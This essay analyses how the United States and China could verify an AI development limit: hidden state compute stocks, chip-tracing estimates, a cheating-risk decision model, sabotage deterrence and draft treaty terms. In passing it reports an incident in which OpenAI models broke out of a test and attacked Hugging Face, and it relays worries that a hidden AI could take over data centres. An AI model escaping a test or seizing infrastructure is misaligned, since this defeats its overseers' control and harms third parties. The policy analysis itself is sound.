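A government could also refuse the visit. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, and that nuclear inspectors already presume the worst when a state won't cooperate. But governments would first have to agree on how many visits to allow. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but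 inspectors might also be spies. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

### How large a hidden stock might be

The most detailed public estimates of a hidden programme come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a course of action. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move existing chips into data centres that each side can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040, about a decade later than it otherwise would.

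Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the two governments to trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project that escapes the search. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has about 200 million, at the start of 2029:

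500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

The untraced 1.5 per cent would be 3 million H100-equivalents, six times the 500,000. The 1.5 per cent allows for what the search might miss, whereas the 500,000 is an assumption about what one project obtains. The group estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute in the year before a deal without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 per cent is just above the top of that range, and the 500,000, or 0.25 per cent, is towards the bottom. Alexander also applies the 98.5 per cent to China's own chips, and 1.5 per cent of one country's stock would be much less than 1.5 per cent of the world's.

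Epoch AI's smuggling figures suggest that 500,000 chips is not too high a number. Smugglers had probably brought more than that into China by the end of 2025, even without a plan to evade a treaty. But the world's stock of chips has been growing so fast that those smuggled chips would be a small part of it by 2029.

A small share of 200 million chips is still a great deal of computing power. The table shows how long various stocks of chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the cap in the opening case. Reaching that cap takes about 160,000 H100-weeks.

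| H100-equivalents | What the figure represents | Share of 200 million | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site satellites reliably detect | 0.005% | 16 weeks |
| 100,000 | A single site that would be difficult to conceal | 0.05% | 11 days |
| 500,000 | The covert project in *Plan A* | 0.25% | 2.2 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for chips smuggled through 2025 | 0.33% | 1.7 days |
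| 3,000,000 | Everything untraced at 98.5 per cent | 1.5% | 9 hours |

These times assume that the chips work together as efficiently as a small cluster does, which they would not if a government split them among distant sites. Even so, a covert project of the size in *Plan A* could exceed the cap repeatedly. Hiding it would not be easy, because at Scher and Thiergart's rate, 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts. The government would have to hide either one enormous site or many smaller ones.

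### Why the project might need more than a decade

Exceeding a fixed cap is much easier than building superintelligence. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculations, China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden chips.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement found this baffling. The reader calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. In the group's scenario for an unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, only a year after the *Plan A* pause takes full effect. The reader didn't understand why the covert project would need more than ten years to do that one year of work.

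The group replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. The rest of the world would be using about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research and development, which is 200 times as much compute as the covert project would have.

If research slowed in proportion to compute, a project with one two-hundredth of the chips would take 200 years to do a year's work. The group's estimate is far shorter, so the group must assume that extra chips bring diminishing returns. A rough check gives a similar answer to the reader's date. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, the project takes √200, or about 14, times as long. With the cube root, it takes about six times as long. This check is much simpler than the group's model and leaves out any research that leaks to the hidden project, but it shows how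 much the answer depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

Leaks matter because *Plan A* would require companies to publish their AI research, while keeping the models' weights secret. The same reader objected that a covert project could then read almost every new idea. The AI Futures Project agreed that the amount of leakage was an open question. It said limiting leaks was one of the main reasons the plan relies on more compute, rather than better algorithms, to improve AI. A covert project could copy a new method from a published paper, but it would still have to obtain any extra chips it needed.

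Publication is also meant to slow algorithmic research, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that rivals can use immediately. Critics doubted that it would. One thought that government regulation could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because regulators would be understaffed and companies would keep testing what the rules allowed. Another said that researchers like to publish, so a requirement to publish might attract them. According to that critic, a member of the group has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

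The group also expects a covert project to be found long before it succeeds. It says better lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without exposing secrets would make both governments very confident by 2040 that no such project existed. This depends on inventions that may not arrive. One member put the chance of lie detectors like those in the scenario at about two in three. Without such lie detectors, the group still thinks a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found, but it is less sure.

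The estimate of more than a decade does not apply directly to a company-only limit, because *Plan A* binds both states and opens their data centres to each other's auditors. If only companies had to declare their chips, a ministry could hold far more than 1.5 per cent of the national stock without hiding any, because inspectors would have no right to ask about its chips.

### If everyone else stops

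A hidden programme is most dangerous when open development has stopped. In *Plan A*, permitted AI continues to improve until it matches the best human experts, so a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents spends years trying to catch up with systems that anyone can use. If the world had halted development instead, the same chips might form the most powerful AI research cluster anywhere.

When a critic proposed a long shutdown, in which governments would destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give little advantage under *Plan A* but might give more under a shutdown. By 2040, the member argued, such a project could have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research completely. Its 100,000 chips would then do work that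 would have taken 1 to 10 million at the start.

The critic was less worried about covert projects, for several reasons:

- Governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would be sincerely afraid of AI and probably wouldn't attempt a secret project.
- Spies would have a better than 70 per cent chance of finding one, and the other side would then very likely bomb it.
- Chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and the project could not replace them.
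- A secretly built superintelligence would still need factories and robots to gain power, and other governments would notice the construction.

The critic added that *Plan A* might be the riskier arrangement, because a hidden AI could take over the enormous data centres and robot industry that the plan allows.

If the figure for chip failures is roughly right, the covert project would be weaker under either plan. Most chips hidden in 2029 would have failed by the mid-2030s, well before a programme lasting more than a decade could finish. But the critic gave the figure as a general impression, without data, and the 70 per cent is a personal guess. Another commenter disputed the argument about fear, saying that each government could still gain by building an AI slightly stronger than the agreed limit, so fear might lead them to set a lower limit without making either more likely to obey it.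 The group's member did not think it obvious which plan was safer.

A freeze that bound only companies would have a similar effect, because an exempt state programme could take the lead with far fewer chips than it would need if companies were still improving their models.

### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, a hidden cluster of a fixed size can produce stronger models. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold, which would leave searchers looking for ever smaller sites. Better chips, and training methods that pass less data between chips, would also let the same work run in smaller or more scattered facilities. How long any detection system remains useful depends on the pace of these changes, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate.

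A small hidden programme might still struggle to invent better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new methods. One commenter on *Plan A* said that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source. If that is roughly right, a hidden programme would make few discoveries itself and would rely mainly on other people's.

Another critic of *Plan A* expects researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, though nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. A limit on large data centres would then fail against everyone, not only secret state programmes. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan does try to slow algorithmic research, and that stricter controls on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

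Daley points out that a model can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by reasoning for longer when it answers a question. A ministry could therefore make a permitted model more capable simply by giving it more computing time.

### Stolen and existing models

A government could steal a model instead of training one from scratch. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a leading state might do this. Over several years, hackers could attack the laboratory's networks while spies recruited its staff, and other teams could tamper with its hardware or study its electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on the subject, said that a government AI project would need SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

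Adapting a stolen or openly available model takes very little computing compared with training a new one. The draft treaty's cap on further training is 10²³ operations, which 160 H100s can reach in a week. A cluster of that size is only slightly larger than the one that fits in a 12-metre container, so satellite images and electricity records probably wouldn't reveal it. Spies or staff might expose it, but a small team has few people who could be recruited as spies or persuaded to talk. A state that only wants to adapt existing models for its analysts or hackers can probably hide the work.

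How quickly investigators must find a programme therefore depends on what it is trying to do. If a covert project needs more than ten years, they can miss it for five and still stop it. If it only has to exceed a cap once, they may have days or weeks. Daley observes that finding a banned run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors could then shut down the data centre and seize every chip in it, but the government would still have a copy of the model.

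## How would Washington and Beijing each judge the risk?

A government that has agreed to limit AI can't be certain what its rival is doing in secret. To decide whether to keep to the limit, it has to weigh the likely gain from restraint against the likely harm if its rival cheats.

### When to stay and when to leave

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the rival runs a hidden programme beyond the limit
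- d, the chance of finding such a programme in time to respond
- L, the loss if the programme succeeds
- G, the gain if both sides hold back, compared with an open race

Count leaving the agreement as zero, since leaving brings back the race. A government that stays faces three possible outcomes. If the rival is honest, the government gains G. If the rival cheats and the government finds out in time, it leaves and is back in the race at roughly zero. If the rival cheats and nobody finds out, the government loses L. Weighting each outcome by its probability, staying is better when

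(1 − p) × G > p × (1 − d) × L

Rearranging this gives the highest chance of cheating that a government should tolerate:

p < G ÷ (G + (1 − d) × L)

Suppose falling behind a secret programme would be five times as bad as mutual restraint would be good. A government with no chance of finding such a programme should leave the agreement if it thinks the probability that the other side is cheating is above 17 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of finding the programme in time, the threshold rises to 29 per cent, and with a 90 per cent chance it rises to 67 per cent.

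Better detection can therefore replace a good deal of trust. Wagman (2026) makes this case in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, drawing on her experience running Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She argues that neither government will hold back unless it is confident the other is constrained too, and that an agreement should make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". In the model, detectability raises d, and penalties lower p because the rival chooses whether to cheat.

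The answer also depends heavily on L. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. War on the Rocks points out that an AI race might lack this basis for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. If the loss were a hundred times the gain, a government with a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating should still leave the agreement once it put the chance that the other side would cheat above 9 per cent.

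The model understates the risk because it assumes that a government acts on what it finds. Britain and the United States learned about Biopreparat in late 1989, but for months they did no more than prepare a private protest. The model also counts every undetected programme as a success, which overstates the risk. If a hidden programme had only a one in four chance of success, L should be a quarter as large.

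If an agreement binds only companies, Washington and Beijing must each allow for the chance that the other is running a covert state programme that the agreement permits, as well as the chance that it is breaking the agreement. Each therefore starts with a higher estimate of the risk than if the agreement also bound states. The other side's reputation for keeping treaties does little to lower that estimate, because an exempt programme doesn't violate the agreement.

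### What a quiet year is worth

Governments can revise their estimates over time. In an example with invented figures, a government starts with a 30 per cent belief that its rival has a hidden programme. If the programme exists, the government has a 50 per cent chance of finding it each year. After a year, it has found nothing.

Imagine 100 such cases. The rival has a programme in 30 of them, and investigators find 15 of those within the year. That leaves 85 cases with no evidence, and a programme exists in 15 of them:

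(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 18 per cent

After one year in which investigators find nothing, the estimate falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, and assumes that investigators never mistake an innocent site for a guilty one.

Detection was much worse for Biopreparat. Western governments had no detailed account of it until fifteen and a half years after the order that created it. One discovery in about fifteen years suggests a yearly chance of detection of roughly one in fifteen, though a single case can't support a precise figure. The table applies both rates to the same starting belief.

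| Years without evidence | Estimate with a 50% yearly chance of detection | Estimate with a 1 in 15 yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 18% |

At Biopreparat's rate, ten quiet years reassure a government about as much as one quiet year does at the better rate.

The difference can change whether a government should stay in the agreement. Suppose a hidden programme needs five years to succeed, and the loss is again five times the gain. If investigators have a 50 per cent chance of finding the programme each year, they have a 97 per cent chance of finding it in time, and a government could stay even if it thought the chance of cheating was as high as 86 per cent. At Biopreparat's rate, they have a 29 per cent chance of finding it in time, and the government could stay only if it put the chance of cheating at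 22 per cent or less. A government that initially puts that chance at 30 per cent should therefore stay in the first case and leave in the second.

In practice a government would not know which rate applied. If it thought the two equally likely, five years without finding evidence of a programme would lower its estimate to about 14 per cent, not 1 per cent, because its intelligence services might simply be bad at detecting one.

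Nobody has measured a yearly detection rate for covert AI programmes, and it would depend heavily on their size. In the Soviet case, the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk gave American analysts good reason in 1980 to raise their estimate of the chance that a covert biological weapons programme existed, however they had interpreted the years before.

### Americans who expect China to cheat

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the American side in AI talks with Beijing. At a public event on 8 September 2026, he rejected a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He was predicting that China would refuse to stop, not that it would agree to stop and then carry on in secret. Verification could help with secret cheating, but not if China openly refused to stop.

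Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. A version of the argument from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank in Virginia, compares the expected cheating to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

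The two legal systems do differ, since an American company can sue its government and its staff can talk to reporters with much less fear than their Chinese counterparts. But while the historical comparisons show that other states have cheated, they don't show that China plans to. Dodge and Hochberg also attribute China's interest in arms control to its lag in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. A country that is behind would gain from slowing the leader even if it kept every promise, so its interest in a deal is poor evidence of bad faith. And if a limit bound only companies, American courts would have nothing to enforce against the NSA, so a Chinese analyst could make the same complaint about the United States.

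Other American analysts doubt that Beijing wants arms control at all. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Chinese government would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts partly because it believes that negotiating with Washington weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. China has also never had a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which persuaded American and Soviet leaders to sign their first agreements within nine months. This account fits China's behaviour in 2026 better, since Beijing did not press for a pause when American companies began to ask for one.

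Disputes over other weapons also affect American estimates. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that, at a UN disarmament conference in early 2026, the United States accused China of secret low-yield nuclear tests. China denied it, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests has not substantiated the charge. An official who believes the accusation will start with a higher p for AI, while one who doesn't may see Washington again claiming more than it can prove.

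The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* instead bases its scepticism on the difficulty of detection. Inspectors under the naval treaties of the 1920s could measure a ship's tonnage, but the institute, a free-market think tank, sees nothing comparable to measure in AI. It thinks inspectors could not tell a research programme that complies with a treaty from one that violates it. If that were true, d would be close to zero and no agreement could survive much suspicion. The claim is fair for small projects and research on algorithms, but too strong for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and many megawatts of power.

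### Americans who think a deal can work

In September 2026 seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they proposed common rules for testing advanced systems and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. A pause agreed between governments could cover state laboratories, but only if its text included them.

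Most supporters of talks want something narrower. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects both a grand bargain and easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. He wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, without revealing the methods they use to extract dangerous information. He is more hopeful than he would have been two years earlier because Chinese laboratories have started to take the same dangers seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

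Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, came to a similar view after six days of meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in April. Two of the three are former national security officials, from the White House staff and the Pentagon's AI centre. The meetings were about loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer reliably oversee or correct, and the three found enough common ground for structured talks. Their evidence is limited to conversations with people who had agreed to meet them, and any Chinese generals with secret programmes were unlikely to disclose them.

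Shared fear of losing control raises G, because both governments gain if neither builds something it can't manage, but that fear doesn't determine what each of them gives up.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the two governments in *Plan A* could fear the same danger and still disagree about who should stay ahead. Washington would find it hard to accept a deal that let China catch up, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections can't resolve that disagreement. Friedman also doubts that the Chinese state is suited to disclosing military-linked work truthfully, which a limit on state programmes would require. He notes that *Plan A* itself puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

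Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That threat might bring Beijing to sign, but a government that signs under duress has more reason to cheat, so the threat could also raise p.

### What Chinese scholars and officials write

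Chinese writers worry openly about American military AI. In March 2026 the Chinese government warned that excessive military use of AI could lead to a future like that in the *Terminator* films, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). The warning followed the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' models.

That June, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a more careful analysis, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). It examines NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in the American security agencies. The researchers note that the memorandum's secret annex makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the rules on autonomous weapons and human oversight will change. They add that countries can see little of how their competitors use military AI and have no settled channels for reporting accidents. When one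 country speeds up, others are likely to follow.

They also see the American state and its AI companies becoming less separate. They argue that Washington regulates the industry lightly but intervenes strongly on national security, and that it has drawn the leading laboratories closer to the security agencies. If Chinese officials share this view, an American promise that bound only companies would not reassure them much. They would expect the agencies to keep whatever the companies had already built and to direct further development.

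The most authoritative recent Chinese text is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, under the name Qing Yuan. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance), Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing says that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, models might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Qing also warns that military AI leaves less time for decisions and that an algorithm's error could escalate a conflict.

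Qing blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive alliances, and argues that these keep eroding trust between the great powers and have made it difficult to cooperate on controlling military AI. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Under that plan, the two armies' own projects would be among the last subjects discussed. The essay does not mention inspections, caps on training or secret state programmes.

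*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?), an earlier commentary on the journal's website, took a harder line on the United States. Zhong Yan wrote it in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk and blames the incident on America's preference for markets over safety. Both writers object to countries putting their own security above that of others, an objection that could apply to export controls or to a limit that exempted one side's agencies.

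The fear that limits would preserve an American lead is well documented for chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a debate in Washington focused mainly on keeping American superiority and stopping China from catching up. Bessent had encouraged that impression by saying the United States could discuss AI with China because it was in the lead. The Fudan researchers call chip sales the most practical and easily checked test of either side's sincerity.

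There is less direct evidence of how Beijing views a pause. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, who is an analyst at the research firm Omdia and not a Chinese official, as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described.

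None of these Chinese texts accuses the United States of secretly training a frontier model. That is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders believe, because intelligence agencies don't publish their estimates and a Party journal has other purposes. Most of what outsiders know about how far Soviet officials believed in a secret American germ weapons programme comes from interviews and papers that appeared much later. The American record has a similar gap, because think tanks and cabinet secretaries speak freely but the CIA's assessment of Chinese state programmes is secret.

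### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. Singer recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. That November the two presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the new Trump administration let the AI talks lapse.

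Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi Jinping to restart talks on AI. He said afterwards that they had discussed working together on "guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the dialogue among the summit's most important results, but warns that competition over AI leaves any such talks vulnerable to concerns over intent, access and verification.

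Bessent described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The Fudan researchers noticed that this framing avoided limits on states. Keeping models from such groups was probably the easiest place to start, because neither government had to give anything up, but it left both countries' military and intelligence programmes out of the discussion.

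The subject had become much more prominent by September. Anthropic's chief executive called for a worldwide slowdown that included China, the senators wrote their letter, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Xi was due in the United States late that month. Bessent was supposed to hold AI talks with Chinese officials beforehand, though the Center for American Progress mentions a report denying that they would happen. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify a future agreement, which would make sense even if neither side was ready to sign one.

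Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work.

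The understanding covers how armies use AI, not what they develop. Either army could secretly train a model of any size and still comply by having an officer approve each major operation. The understanding doesn't make a hidden programme less likely or easier to find. It may slightly reduce the harm such a programme could do, if the rival keeps a person in charge of launching attacks. But compliance would be very hard to check, because satellites can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

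Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. That competition continued on 16 November, the day *Qiushi* published its essay, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

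### How hedging makes suspicion come true

A government that suspects its rival of cheating can also stay in the agreement and start a secret programme of its own as insurance. This reduces L, because a rival's breakthrough does less damage to a country that isn't far behind. If insurance cut the loss from five times the gain to twice the gain, a government that couldn't detect cheating could tolerate a 33 per cent chance of it instead of 17 per cent. A nervous government might therefore stay in an agreement it would otherwise leave.

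The rival can reason in the same way. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and provoke a response. Suppose each government would start a secret programme if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that the other had one. Washington puts the chance at 30 per cent, so it starts a programme. If Beijing knows roughly how Washington thinks, it should now be almost certain that an American programme exists, so it starts one too, which makes Washington's fear correct even if it was mistaken at first.

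A company-only limit makes hedging more likely because it leaves hedging legal. If an agreement also bound the state, a government that hedged would be in breach and would risk sanctions or the collapse of the deal. If state agencies are exempt, a defence ministry can hedge at the cost of some chips and salaries, and it would have trouble explaining to its leaders why it hadn't.

Neither side can easily tell whether the other is insuring itself or trying to get ahead. The American agencies' request for $9 billion of chips looks prudent in Washington. A Chinese planner who reads about it, and knows that NSPM-11 has a secret annex, might reasonably assume that the United States is trying to get ahead. Americans have drawn similar conclusions about China from a guarded building site near Beijing. Soviet planners had part of the same problem when they suspected that the American germ weapons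 programme had continued in secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think promises to stop are close to useless. They argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification "each side, fearing the other's secret work, would simply continue". They would rely on threats instead.

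Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin by spying on the developers, then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, they could launch overt cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none tries for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they have admitted it.

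The threat has one clear advantage over a company-only limit. It doesn't depend on anybody breaking a rule, so a government could threaten an exempt military programme just as easily as it could threaten a company. In the decision model, the threat lowers p by making secret work riskier. It also makes detection more valuable, because the government that finds a programme can try to stop it.

But a state can only sabotage a project it can find. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that a huge project would be exposed. They reject the idea of an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because satellites would easily spot a compound in the desert. Building such a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They also think that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging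 service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

Those arguments apply much less well to a covert state programme. A cleared team in a guarded building might not use Slack or bring phones to work, and a cluster of 10,000 chips is far smaller than the supercomputers they have in mind. They would probably answer that a small project could not win a monopoly. That is plausible while companies keep improving their models, but less so once a limit has stopped them.

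The threat could also encourage concealment, since a government has a reason to move its most important work out of sight if rivals are ready to attack the data centres they can see. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, but a state could hide its work in an ordinary-looking warehouse without fortifying anything. Friedman worries that because *Plan A* would deliberately leave data centres open to attack, a false alarm might pressure their owners to use them before they lost them.

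A data centre that serves a consumer chatbot can look the same from outside as one that trains a military model, and bombing the wrong one could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their sites to inspection so that rivals don't have to rely only on spying, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is building a forbidden model. They argue that a treaty without verification would be toothless, but their own proposal needs much of the same verification.

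In the mid-1980s, the United States could have tried to sabotage the Soviet military sites that its intelligence agencies had identified, but not most of Biopreparat, whose purpose was still hidden.

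## What terms would bring state programmes under a limit?

Suppose a defence ministry owns a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents and uses them to run a company's finished model for its analysts. If the chips worked together efficiently, they could also train a new model to the 10²⁶ cap in about eight weeks. An agreement between the United States and China could treat the data centre in at least four ways.

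### Four designs

The most direct design is a rule under which each government promises not to exceed the cap and not to let anyone else under its jurisdiction exceed it. A defence ministry could keep using its current model for any military purpose, but it could not train a new one above the cap. The Biological Weapons Convention has this form. It gave other governments grounds to complain about Biopreparat, the covert Soviet weapons programme, but no way to inspect it, so this kind of rule needs a separate system of checks. Without one, a government might refuse because its army would give up real capability in return for a promise it could not verify.

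An agreement could instead regulate chips and data centres, whoever owns them. Every cluster above a certain size would go on a shared register and be open to inspection. A government could not excuse an undeclared data centre by saying that it belonged to the army. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists what inspectors could check at a declared site, including the chips' identifying numbers, their total computing power, their activity logs and the records of large training runs. Small clusters, research on algorithms and the use of finished models would stay unrestricted unless another clause covered them. The obvious reason for a government to refuse is that rivals would learn from the register where its army keeps its computers and could target them in a war.

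A declared military allowance would limit how much AI armies use, on the assumption that they will use some. A defence ministry could run approved models on up to, say, 20,000 H100-equivalents at declared sites, but could not train new models there. START I, a nuclear treaty, similarly let Washington and Moscow each deploy 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors of an AI allowance would have to count the chips and also do the harder job of confirming that nobody was training models on them. A defence minister might prefer this to a stricter rule but would dislike giving a rival a say over which models to approve. Armies also want to adapt models to their own data, so the allowance would probably have to permit some further training.

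Governments could also begin with a company-only limit and set a date for extending it to their own agencies. This design would be the easiest to sign, and the ministry could train whatever it liked until that date. But the second stage might never come. Article IX of the BWC committed its parties to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons but set no deadline, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature almost 21 years after the BWC did. A ministry that had used the first stage to build a large model would also have more to lose from the second.

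Two extra terms would reduce that danger. The limit on companies could lapse automatically if the state's duties had not begun by the agreed date, so a government that stalled would also release its rival's companies from the limit. The first stage could forbid companies to sell or rent large clusters to security agencies, since a cap would leave companies with spare chips.

| Design | Could the ministry train above the cap? | Would it have to declare the data centre? | What could foreign inspectors check there? |
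|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the state and everyone under it | No | Only if the agreement added that duty | Nothing, unless the agreement added inspections |
| Rule on chips, whoever owns them | No, if the cap applied to every registered chip | Yes | The number, type and use of the chips |
| Declared military allowance | No | Yes | The number of chips, and whether any were training a model |
| Companies first, the state later | Yes, until the date | Not until the date | Nothing until the date |

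### The treaty drafted at MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that combines a rule on states with a rule on chips. Each party would promise not to conduct training runs above the treaty's thresholds and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The draft has no exemption for armies or intelligence agencies.

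Its thresholds are low:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval in advance.
- The treaty bans new runs above 10²⁴, a hundredth of the cap in the opening case and less than DeepSeek used for a model called V3.
- Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility within 120 days, and governments update the register at least every 90 days.

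The ministry's 20,000 chips could perform 10²² operations in about eight minutes and 10²⁴ in about 13 hours, so the treaty would affect ordinary military work. To tune its existing model on intelligence reports using slightly more than 10²² operations, the ministry would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site. American and Chinese inspectors could therefore stop each other's militaries from tuning a model, and it is hard to imagine either military accepting this.

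The draft makes one concession to secrecy in Article VII, which lets the technical body vary its checks at sites sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. MIRI's drafters recognise that armies and spy agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that somebody must still verify that no dangerous work happens at these sites. They also admit that other parties might find lighter checks unfair. The concession applies to chip monitoring and does not remove the approval rule for training.

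The draft improves on the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect, by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser would have to prove the size of a training run but not its purpose. Outsiders could never establish the purpose of the work in Soviet laboratories.

A party that suspects a breach notifies the accused, who has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation does not resolve the suspicion, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the order. Until then, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Each country can receive up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

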